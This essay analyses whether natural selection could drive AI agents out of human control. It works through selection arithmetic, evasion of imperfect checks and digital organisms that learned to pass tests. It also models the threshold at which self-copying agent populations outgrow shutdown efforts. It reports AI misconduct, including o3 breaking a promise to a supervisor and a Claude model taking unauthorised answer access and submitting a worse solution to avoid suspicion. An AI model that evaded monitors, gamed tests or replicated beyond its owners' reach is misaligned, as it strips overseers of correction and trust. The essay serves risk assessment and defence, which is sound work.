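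The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that people and AI could come to function as a single "evolutionary individual". Their idea, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), is based on the way once-separate living things have combined in the past.

Their main example is the complex cell of animals and plants, which evolved from a partnership between two kinds of microbe. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they created AI.

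For natural selection to act on a partnership, the partnership itself has to reproduce, and its offspring have to resemble it. An outside rule can make this happen. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with two types of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed green and the other red. Researchers put mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of the mixtures, discarded the rest, and used each one they had kept to start two new ones.

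When the researchers chose the 30 at random, the green bacteria, which grew slightly faster, took over every well within 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to half red and half green, which looked yellow, both types survived together. The researchers' rule made each type's survival depend on the mixture, even though the bacteria had no built-in tendency to cooperate.

Rainey imagines a society with a similar rule, in which every child receives an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. Combinations of genes and AI systems that helped people raise more children would then become more common. He also considers AI systems that reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. Today's language models fit neither case. Developers update them repeatedly, but they don't reproduce independently, so they can influence how people live without forming a new organism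 with them.

His business example seems more relevant to the near future. Companies compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new office and hire staff to work with it. The new office would resemble the old one, and competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful copies. People who followed the AI system's routines would be more likely to keep their jobs.

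Rainey's most useful point for the argument about gradual loss of control is that people may not recognise the loss while it is happening. They made the AI system and first used it as a tool, so it may still look like a tool long after they have reorganised their lives around it. This somewhat supports the premise that people won't act in time.

He calls the analysis of humans and AI speculative, and the version involving families seems especially unlikely. A human generation takes decades, while AI models change within months, so natural selection among families could hardly keep up. People can also become dependent on AI without forming a new organism with it, as a city depends on electricity. Most of the practical concern is about this ordinary dependence, which doesn't require evolutionary theory to explain.

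Hochberg says such a merger would not be "necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions reduced the independence of the parts but produced more complex and stable forms of life. That may be true of the whole organism, but human control depends on what happens to one of its parts, the humans. The ancestors of mitochondria lost their independence when they merged with another cell.

### A rule for judging comparisons

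Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems. In *Against "Human-AI Co-Evolution"*, Bryson (2025) argues that the power to engineer something gives people a different kind of responsibility from the one they have towards true evolution. Her warning is fair, because comparing AI agents to invasive species or tiger cubs can make a company's decision to release a product sound like a natural event. But a comparison can still be useful if it leads to a question that someone can answer by studying AI.

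The invasive species comparison suggests checking whether agents can keep running after their owners stop paying for them. The tiger cub comparison suggests retesting an agent whenever it gains a new capability, and the domestic animal comparison suggests finding out who decides which systems get copied. A comparison fails on any point where the answer for AI differs from the answer for the animal, even if it fits well elsewhere.

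Comparisons like these can suggest mechanisms to look for, but they can't show how likely those mechanisms are. The ten percent rule roughly describes what happens to plants and animals, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion of AI systems to cause harm. Nor can anyone estimate the danger by deciding whether AI is more like a tiger cub or a Labrador puppy, because they would need to know how dangerous AI is before they could choose.

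## Would natural selection favour agents that escape control?

Natural selection could favour agents that escape control if agents copied themselves and nobody decided which copies survived. Today companies decide which AI systems to train, release and retire, so selection mostly favours what companies and their customers want. Researchers disagree about how long that will last, and about whether people who keep choosing the most intelligent systems will gradually lose the ability to choose.

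Natural selection is the spread of inherited traits that help their carriers leave more copies of themselves. It is a more useful comparison than toads or tiger cubs because biologists have worked out what it requires, so we can check whether AI meets those requirements.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer because it was slow and often failed to display pages properly. Microsoft moved on to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's technology spread because a rival copied it.

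The Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads, expresses this mathematically. If copies are exactly like their parents, then:

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* measures the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose two agents ask before spending money and leave two copies each, while two others don't ask and leave three each. The covariance between not asking and the number of copies is 0.25, and the average number of copies is 2.5, so the share of agents that don't ask rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The result is the same whether the agents copied themselves or a manager copied the ones that worked faster.

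AI already meets the conditions for natural selection in this broad sense. Companies sell different models, and customers give them different instructions, tools and memories. New systems resemble earlier ones because computers can copy files exactly, and developers reuse data and designs even when they train a new model from scratch. Popular models run millions of times, while companies retire unpopular ones. But there may be less variation than one would expect from the number of products, because many firms rent the same few models.

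Some biologists would require more. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, published in 2022, argues that computers cannot evolve to replace people unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. Maize, for example, has evolved greatly in farmers' fields, but its kernels stay on the cob, so it depends on people to sow them. A farmer who dislikes a variety can stop planting it. AI can likewise evolve while people do all the copying, but it would have to copy itself before evolution could free it from human control.

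### Why might selection produce selfish agents?

In the best-known case for worry, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long, because lions that carried it would father fewer cubs.

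Hendrycks imagines one company that instructs its agent never to break the law and a less responsible one that instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable and hard to detect, so it will tend to do better. Other companies will copy it or lose business. An agent that only appears useful may also sell as well as one that is useful. On this argument, a few careful developers cannot solve the problem, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

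How far Hendrycks's argument holds depends on enforcement. Customers may leave a firm whose agent commits fraud, and a court may fine it more than the fraud earned. If investigators catch most offences, selection favours agents that obey the law. The argument is strongest where customers and regulators cannot see what an agent does.

His definition of selfishness is also too broad. He writes that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but by that standard a dishwasher could be selfish. People do choose labour-saving machines, so selection for "selfish" AI in this sense is almost certain and not very alarming. The alarming claim, that selection favours agents that deceive people or resist correction, needs separate evidence.

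### How a rare variant becomes the majority

Even a small advantage can make a rare trait common. Suppose 1% of a large population of agents skip a safety check. They finish slightly more work, so they leave 10% more copies in each generation than the agents that perform it. At the start there is one careless agent for every 99 careful ones, and the ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation:

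careless agents per careful agent after *n* generations = 1.1ⁿ / 99

| Generation | Share that skips the check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 49 | 51.9% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

The careless agents become the majority in generation 49, but for more than half of that time they make up less than a tenth of the population. If they started out a hundred times rarer, with only one agent in 10,000 skipping the check, they would take only about twice as long, becoming the majority in generation 97.

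The calculation assumes that every copy inherits the trait, that the advantage stays at 10% however common the trait becomes, and that nobody intervenes. It also assumes a population large enough for luck not to matter. A single careless agent might easily leave no copies. If each agent in its line leaves a random number of copies, averaging 1.1, the line has about an 82% chance of dying out.

The example also measures time in generations, which could be short or long. If a generation is a new model release every three months, 49 generations take more than 12 years, and the company has a chance to reconsider before each release. If agents copy themselves every hour, 49 generations take about two days. Hendrycks imagines many generations passing within minutes, but this is possible only if agents can make and run their own copies.

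People can cancel a 10% advantage quite easily. For every ten copies that a group of careful agents leaves, an equally large group of careless ones leaves 11. If people find and delete one of those 11 before it copies itself, the careless agents' share of the population stays the same, and if they delete two, it shrinks. They could also remove the advantage by making the check faster, or replace every agent with a copy saved before the trait appeared. Only restoring the saved copy works without recognising the careless agents or knowing why they do better, although people still have to notice that something is wrong.

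### Could imperfect control make things worse?

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* about evolvable AI, meaning systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, describes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people's control erodes.

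Their most troubling claim is that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria, killing the susceptible ones and leaving the resistant ones with less competition.

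Selection for evasion could be strong. Suppose a check deletes a share *d* of ordinary misbehaving agents but always misses a rare type that evades it. Each evader is then 1/(1 − *d*) times as likely to survive as an ordinary misbehaving agent. That makes evaders twice as likely to survive if the check deletes half of the ordinary type, and 100 times as likely if it deletes 99%. If 100 of a million misbehaving agents are evaders, two rounds of the stricter check leave about 100 of each type.

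But those two rounds have also reduced a million misbehaving agents to about 200. The check makes control worse only if people, or the agents themselves, then rebuild the population from the survivors. Unlike a doctor treating a bacterial infection, a company can replace its agents with a copy saved earlier, provided it still controls where they run and realises that it needs to replace them.

Müller and colleagues also explain why the history of animal breeding may be a poor guide to AI. Farmers selected livestock for traits such as milk and wool production, which don't help an animal evade the farmer. Developers, however, select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems deceive people and escape. A system could also harm people without being more intelligent than they are, just as the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects despite having no intelligence.

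The researchers have identified a real difference, but whether selecting for intelligence reduces control depends on whether the more intelligent variants also tend to be less obedient, and on whether the breeder selects for obedience too. Shepherds bred border collies to be both clever and responsive, and a more capable AI model can also be better at following complicated instructions. Unlike a collie at a sheepdog trial, though, a capable model may recognise that it is in a safety test and behave better while the test lasts.

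AI could also evolve faster than animals do. An agent can pass on what it has learned during its lifetime, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit strong arms from years of hammering. The researchers also suggest that a language model could work out what it needed in order to replicate, then find code that does it, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

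Their main recommendation is that people keep absolute, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would remove the danger they describe, but it's hard to see how anyone could achieve it when people can already download capable models and run them at home.

### Programs that evolved to cheat

Experiments with simple programs support the claim that evolution can produce cheating without intelligence. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long. Random errors altered some copies, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

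Ray did not design any of the programs that evolved next. Parasites soon appeared. Some were only 45 instructions long because they had lost the code for copying themselves, and they used the code of neighbouring programs instead. They copied faster because they were shorter. They could not take over completely, because they needed hosts and some hosts evolved resistance. Later, other programs evolved that exploited the parasites by using the parasites' processing time to copy themselves.

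A second case is closer to the problem of safety testing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

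This worked for a while, but then copying speeds began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, so they passed and then copied quickly once back in the main environment. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs resembled those in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to speed up at random, only some of the time, so enough of them passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors had.

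These organisms were short programs with no understanding of tests. Mutants that happened to behave differently in the test survived it, and their descendants inherited that behaviour. This is good evidence that selection can defeat a fixed test, and a reason to keep changing tests and to measure behaviour during ordinary use.

These experiments are weaker evidence that AI agents will escape from people. Ray's programs could run only on his simulated computer. He and Ofria lost control over which traits evolved, but both could stop their experiments whenever they liked. The digital organisms also had nothing to do but reproduce, while a company keeps an AI agent because it does a job, and will replace it if it stops doing that job.

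### How close is AI to running wild?

Friederich and Boudry, who compare AI to domestic animals, wrote their paper as a reply to Hendrycks. It uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The more control intelligent planners have over evolution, the less it resembles the blind process that produced wild animals. Friederich and Boudry argue that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but that people who can look ahead shape its products.

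Boudry nonetheless takes the danger from evolution seriously. In his Quillette essay, he finds it a better reason for worry than Russell's argument about the machine that fetches coffee. Russell's argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation, whereas natural selection has long produced selfish and aggressive creatures.

In "Domesticated, not feral", a letter published in *PNAS* in July 2026, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded with several arguments in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

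Their best argument is that a breeder can fully control reproduction and still choose a dangerous system. People judge a complex AI system mainly by its behaviour in tests, much as a breeder judges a dog without reading its genes, so they can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then give it ten million tasks, about 100 will end in disaster.

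Müller and colleagues also argue that deception could move AI from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. An agent that could deceive people would gain leverage over them and could use it to obtain more capabilities, including the ability to replicate with variation. They point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but it removes one barrier to uncontrolled evolution.

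They are less convincing on precaution. They quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. But they go further and argue that the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This could justify almost any measure, however costly, as long as some expert feared the collapse of society. The precautionary argument supports cheap measures, such as keeping records of how agents change, much better than it supports absolute control over the copying of every AI system. Oddly, they also cite the converging "intuition" of Hendrycks and their own team as a cause for alarm, although they describe the threat in their letter's title as "too grave to be left to intuition".

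Boudry seems right that, for now, AI development is more like breeding than an ecosystem. OpenAI deactivated the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and no one has reported that the model left any descendants. Müller and colleagues are right that even good breeders can make serious mistakes. Neither side has explained how to tell when AI development has changed from breeding to an ecosystem.

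### What would a warning sign look like?

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether an agent and the software around it form a complete evolutionary loop, and they list five properties to assess. If the landlord ran her email agent on software like OpenClaw, it would already have some of these properties.

| Property | How far the landlord's agent would meet it |
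|---|---|
| Replicates or starts new instances by itself | Partly, if it can start sub-agents, but she pays for the computing |
| Keeps changes that later versions can inherit | Yes, because it stores its memory and rules in files |
| Has ways to produce variation | Yes, if it can edit those files or install new tools |
| Faces selection | Weakly, because she keeps the set-up that works best |
| Can reach the outside world | Yes, through email, scripts and messaging |

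The main thing missing is the ability to replicate without help. If her agent could rent a server and start a second copy there without her knowledge, the loop would be nearly complete, even though the underlying model had not changed. Rana and Singh's approach would detect this, which a test of the model alone might miss.

They want developers of high-impact agents to record how each version's instructions, memories and tools descend from earlier ones, which resembles the method that finally worked for Ofria. They also propose firm limits under which no agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would carry a signature that its developer can revoke. Developers would also test in advance whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

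These rules are sensible, but most are prohibitions rather than the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh ask for. They do not specify how much "evolvability" is too much. The 49-generation example suggests one measure. If an unwanted variant leaves *r* times as many copies as the ordinary agents, people must catch more than 1 − 1/*r* of its copies in each generation to make it rarer. This threshold is about 9% for a variant with a 10% advantage, 50% for one that leaves twice as many copies, and 90% for one that leaves ten times as many. A company could estimate its catch rate by planting harmless variants among its agents, but the estimate would be too high for variants that hide better than the planted ones.

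### Does training select unwanted traits?

A form of selection already operates whenever a company trains a model by reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader scoring its responses. Behaviours that the grader rewards become more common within that one model, although nothing copies itself. The developer is still the breeder, but relies on the grader's scores to select behaviours.

This allows a trait called reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of fake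 articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and the developer another, and the second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it thought the grader preferred, their beliefs about the grader must have caused the difference. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in its instructions or suspect a test.

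They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turned out to require it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
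|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. The researchers also checked that their method could detect a known preference. When they trained models to please one authority, the method generally identified that authority. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also sided with the grader much more than the original model did.

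These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product the public used. The trend also appeared on only some of the tasks, and it may not hold for other models. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that all such training produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the original finding, because it was one person's project during a training course and Olmo may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3.

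One possible explanation is the variety of the training. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one kind of puzzle. A trick that works only on that puzzle helps it earn reward in every round, and so does a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. If the developer instead uses 100 kinds of puzzle, each trick helps in only ten rounds, while the general habit still helps in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* explores this in a simplified mathematical model, where reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough.

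*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, attempts to quantify such arguments. It introduces a method for calculating which training pressures make a given trait more or less common, and tests it on real training runs. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

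Like reward-seeking, doing what the developer intends works across many environments, as long as the graders reward it. Varied training should therefore weaken tricks that work in only a few environments, without necessarily favouring reward-seeking over good intentions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that training will produce models that pursue reward or something similar, partly because developers have ways to help well-intentioned models score equally well. The risk of favouring reward-seeking is greatest where graders make mistakes, because a reward-seeking model exploits those mistakes to score higher than a model that does the job properly.

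A reward-seeking model hasn't escaped control in the way a self-copying agent would. It responds to whoever sets the rewards, which might make it easier to steer while people are watching. Problems arise when the grader is wrong or when the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

Developers might try to fix this by adding a monitor that penalises cheating, but an imperfect monitor can have the effect Müller and colleagues describe. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports experiments in which models given such penalties learned to cheat in ways the monitor didn't detect. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

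Cloud proposes keeping the monitor out of the reward. When the monitor flags a response, training can change only a separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which the developer later deletes. The model therefore gains nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor. Deleting the extra parameters reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models kept their improved performance on the intended tasks. The largest model in these reinforcement learning experiments had 8 billion parameters. Cloud found a similar effect in a model with 32 billion parameters. It learned from the work of stronger models that had cheated, but it did not learn to cheat. The method remains unproven on the much larger models that companies use as agents.

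## Could a population of agents keep itself going and grow?

A population of agents could keep itself going if it gained members at least as fast as it lost them. Nobody has publicly documented a population that does this. *Ecology of AI Agents*, an October 2026 paper by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka of Harvard University and NTT Research, uses a mathematical model to show how one might begin. In the model, a small group of agents can die out while a larger group of the same agents grows, so a population can start growing even if no individual agent becomes more capable.

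### Who counts as a member?

Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, not computers or files, as members of a population. A model copied to a disk becomes a member only once it is running and can help add others. An agent and its sub-agents count as one member if they act as one system. A population can also grow by recruiting agents that are already running, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. Unlike natural selection, this kind of growth doesn't require new members to inherit traits.

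The model divides time into rounds, each about as long as one attempt to add members. Three quantities determine whether the population grows:

- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- κ (kappa), the average number of new members that a success adds for each existing member
- μ (mu), the share of members that the population loses each round, because they run out of computing budget, lose their access or get shut down.

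Suppose a success adds one new agent for every two existing ones, so κ is 0.5, and one agent in five disappears each round, so μ is 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

### Agents that work alone

If each agent makes its own attempts and succeeds with probability *q*, then a population of *N* agents gains κ*qN* members in an average round and loses μ*N*:

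change in *N* per round = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ, which is 0.4 in the example. If each agent succeeds 10% of the time, ten agents gain 0.5 members and lose 2 each round, while 1,000 agents gain 50 and lose 200, so both populations shrink by 15%. A larger population takes longer to die out, but only more capable agents or weaker defences could make it grow. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a similar condition, that agents must start new copies faster than copies are taken down.

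### Agents that work together

In 1932 the ecologists W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better in larger populations. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* explains that a weak Allee effect only slows a small population's growth, while a strong one makes the population shrink if it is below a threshold size. A strong Allee effect can protect a country from invasive species, because a few newcomers that travel far from the main population may die out even where conditions suit them, according to *The spread of non‐native species*.

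Crawley and Tanaka apply this to agents that pool their work in one attempt each round. The population still needs a success probability above μ/κ, but that probability now rises with the number of agents.

They treat the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions. Suppose that looking one step further ahead doubles the number of sequences to check. Twice as many agents can then look one step further, provided they divide the work well and share what they find. If each further step rescues about 13% of the attempts that would otherwise have failed, doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 0.87. For any population at least as large as a tested group of *N*₀ agents, which succeeds with probability *p*₀, the chance of success is:

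*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^−β

β (beta) is the collaboration gain, which measures how much extra agents help. It is 0.2 in this example, because 2^−0.2 is about 0.87. The population threshold is the size at which *p*(*N*) equals μ/κ:

threshold = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

If ten agents succeed 10% of the time and the population needs 40%, the threshold is 10 × (0.9/0.6)⁵, or about 76 agents.

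| Agents | Chance of success | Average gain per round | Average loss per round | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 30 | 28% | 4.2 | 6 | −1.8 |
| 76 | 40% | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 51% | 51 | 40 | +11 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 321 | 200 | +121 |

A small gain in ability lowers the threshold considerably. If a better model lets ten agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold falls from 76 agents to about 57. A population of 60 that had been dying out would then start to grow.

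These are averages, and luck matters a lot when all the agents share one attempt. A population of 100 is above the threshold, but it has about a one-in-three chance of failing twice in a row, which would leave 64 agents, below the threshold. Luck could therefore cause a population slightly above the threshold to die out, or allow one slightly below it to survive.

### How much do extra agents help?

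The threshold depends heavily on the collaboration gain, and the available measurements for security tasks are far below 0.2. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, the gain was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. On difficult web searches, it was between 0.113 and 0.328.

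With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threshold is about 3,600 agents for a gain of 0.069 and about 110 million for a gain of 0.025. Each fit also uses only three group sizes, and neither task involves adding members to a population. So we can't yet use the formula to determine whether any real threshold is within reach, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that we can.

Results from larger groups suggest similarly modest gains. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Across five very hard programs, a single agent's version passed 19% of the tests on average, while a version by 128 agents passed 29%. For one of them, the document converter pandoc, the score was 34% with one agent and 51% with 128, but only 55% with 1,024. These results imply collaboration gains of about 0.03 for the five programs and 0.06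 for pandoc.

Teams can also do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis that was easy to divide up, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps depended on one another. But each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. In the population model, new members bring computing power with them, so the results are better evidence about dividing up a fixed amount of work than about adding more.

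They also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could get more than about 45% of a task right. Better agents might therefore gain less from cooperating, which would partly offset their greater ability. If ten agents' chance of success rose from 10% to 15% and the collaboration gain stayed at 0.2, the threshold would fall from 76 to 57. If the gain fell to 0.15, the threshold would instead rise to about 102.

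The model's simplest version also assumes that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 increased completed tasks by 82% for OpenAI's o3-mini and slightly more than doubled them for o3, but one measure of efficiency fell by at least half for both. Better organisation might reduce such losses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that limiting which agents interact can preserve many of the benefits of working in parallel.

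Crawley and Tanaka calculate how the threshold changes when coordination becomes harder. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate, and the collaboration gain is 0.035. If useful work doubles with the population, the threshold is 463 agents. If it rises by only about 65% with each doubling, the threshold is 1,714. If extra agents eventually interfere with one another so much that total useful work falls, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents. If useful work levels off because of a bottleneck, such as a shared message channel, there may be no threshold, because even an enormous population would never succeed often enough.

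### What if losses rise or computers run out?

The basic model makes three other assumptions that help the population grow without limit: the share of members lost stays constant, computing power never becomes scarce, and a larger population is no easier to detect. Changing any one of them makes a large difference in the example with a threshold of 76.

| Change to the example | Sizes at which the population grows |
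|---|---|
| None | Above 76 agents |
| Losses rise from 20% to 30% a round | Above 577 |
| Losses rise to 50% a round | None |
| The agents can reach only 1,000 computers, and each success adds fewer members as these fill up | About 126 to 229 |
| Losses start at 20% and rise by one percentage point for every 100 agents | About 88 to 1,300 |
| Losses start at 20% and rise by five percentage points for every 100 agents | None |

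The first two changes are encouraging for defenders. They don't have to catch every agent, and shutting agents down modestly faster can move the threshold a long way. Once losses reach 50%, the population couldn't grow even if every attempt succeeded, because each success adds only one agent, which is just enough to replace the losses.

A shortage of computers limits the size of a population of agents but doesn't necessarily prevent one. With 10,000 computers within reach instead of 1,000, the threshold would be about 78 and growth would stop at around 4,600 agents. Computing power is probably a serious limit for the strongest models now. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that running a frontier model takes roughly a million dollars' worth of hardware. It predicts that the cost will fall enough for self-replicating models to appear by the end of 2027. That prediction is based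 partly on an answer from a forecasting service, which is thin evidence for such a precise date.

Some agents would be much easier to copy. *Personality self-replicators* points out that copying an agent like OpenClaw means copying only a few text files, though the copies still need access to a language model that runs elsewhere. If they all depend on one company's model, that company could cut off many of them at once, so the population might shrink suddenly rather than lose agents at a constant rate.

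The risk of detection could rise or fall as a population of agents grows. A thousand agents leave more traces than ten, so a large population might lose members faster even if it is better at breaking into computers. Ecologists make the same point about animals. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* distinguishes a benefit of numbers to one part of population growth, such as survival, from a benefit to overall growth, which doesn't necessarily follow.

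On the other hand, a large population might overwhelm the people trying to stop it. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* lists a similar cause of Allee effects in animals. Predators can eat only so much, so each animal is safer in a large population. Suppose that security staff can shut down ten agents a round, however many there are, and that the agents have no other losses. Agents that work alone and succeed 10% of the time would add 5% to their population each round. A population below 200 would add fewer than ten agents a round and die out, while one above 200 would grow. So if defenders can't keep up, a population threshold can appear even without cooperation. The basic model excludes this possibility because it assumes that losses are always the same share of the population.

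### Copying once is not enough

Tests in 2025 and 2026 generally found that AI models could do much of the work of replicating themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models still couldn't reliably complete some key steps. Later in 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that some models completed the whole process in a test.

A test in which an agent completes every step of replication shows only that it can add a member to a population under the test's conditions. Whether the population could sustain itself also depends on how many more agents the new member would add and how quickly people would find and remove them, which the test doesn't show. Tests of separate steps show even less. The UK's AI Security Institute says that a model that passes all of the institute's tests of individual replication skills might still fail to combine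 them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides a little evidence about losses. METR assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, these agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust against active attempts to shut them down. In the model's terms, they might have added members but would probably have lost them quickly once people responded. METR made this assessment several months before the attack on Hugging Face, and newer AI models may be harder to remove.

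### Testing larger groups

The argument about gradual loss of control usually concerns growth in agents' abilities and permissions. The population model adds a third factor, the number of agents, which can also grow in steps that look reasonable. Suppose a company expands from 50 agents to 60 and then to 80. It hasn't installed a better model or granted any new permission, so it may see no reason to repeat its safety tests. But if those agents were already trying to add members without permission, the last step would take them past the threshold of 76. A company whose agents make no such attempts can run any number of them without starting a takeoff.

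An accurate test on a small group could therefore still be misleading. A laboratory that saw ten of these agents die out might conclude that the model was safe and then deploy 1,000 of them. Crawley and Tanaka point to a similar gap at OpenAI, which ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

They propose that companies increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how the group's abilities change, and re-estimate the threshold for each new model. This is sensible, but the estimates could be badly wrong if companies use small groups to predict how much larger ones will behave. In the example, a collaboration gain of 0.05 puts the threshold at about 33,000 agents, while a gain of 0.06 puts it at about 8,600, and a test with 16 agents could easily fail to distinguish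 the two gains. Companies would need to test groups close to the size they plan to deploy, and measure how quickly their staff could find and shut down unauthorised agents.

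## Could people lose control even if no AI seeks power?

People could still lose control if economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they need them. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, each AI system does roughly what its owner asks, but together the systems replace people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and people lose the influence that came with those roles. People could find and shut down a population of self-copying agents, but in this scenario there may be no such target.

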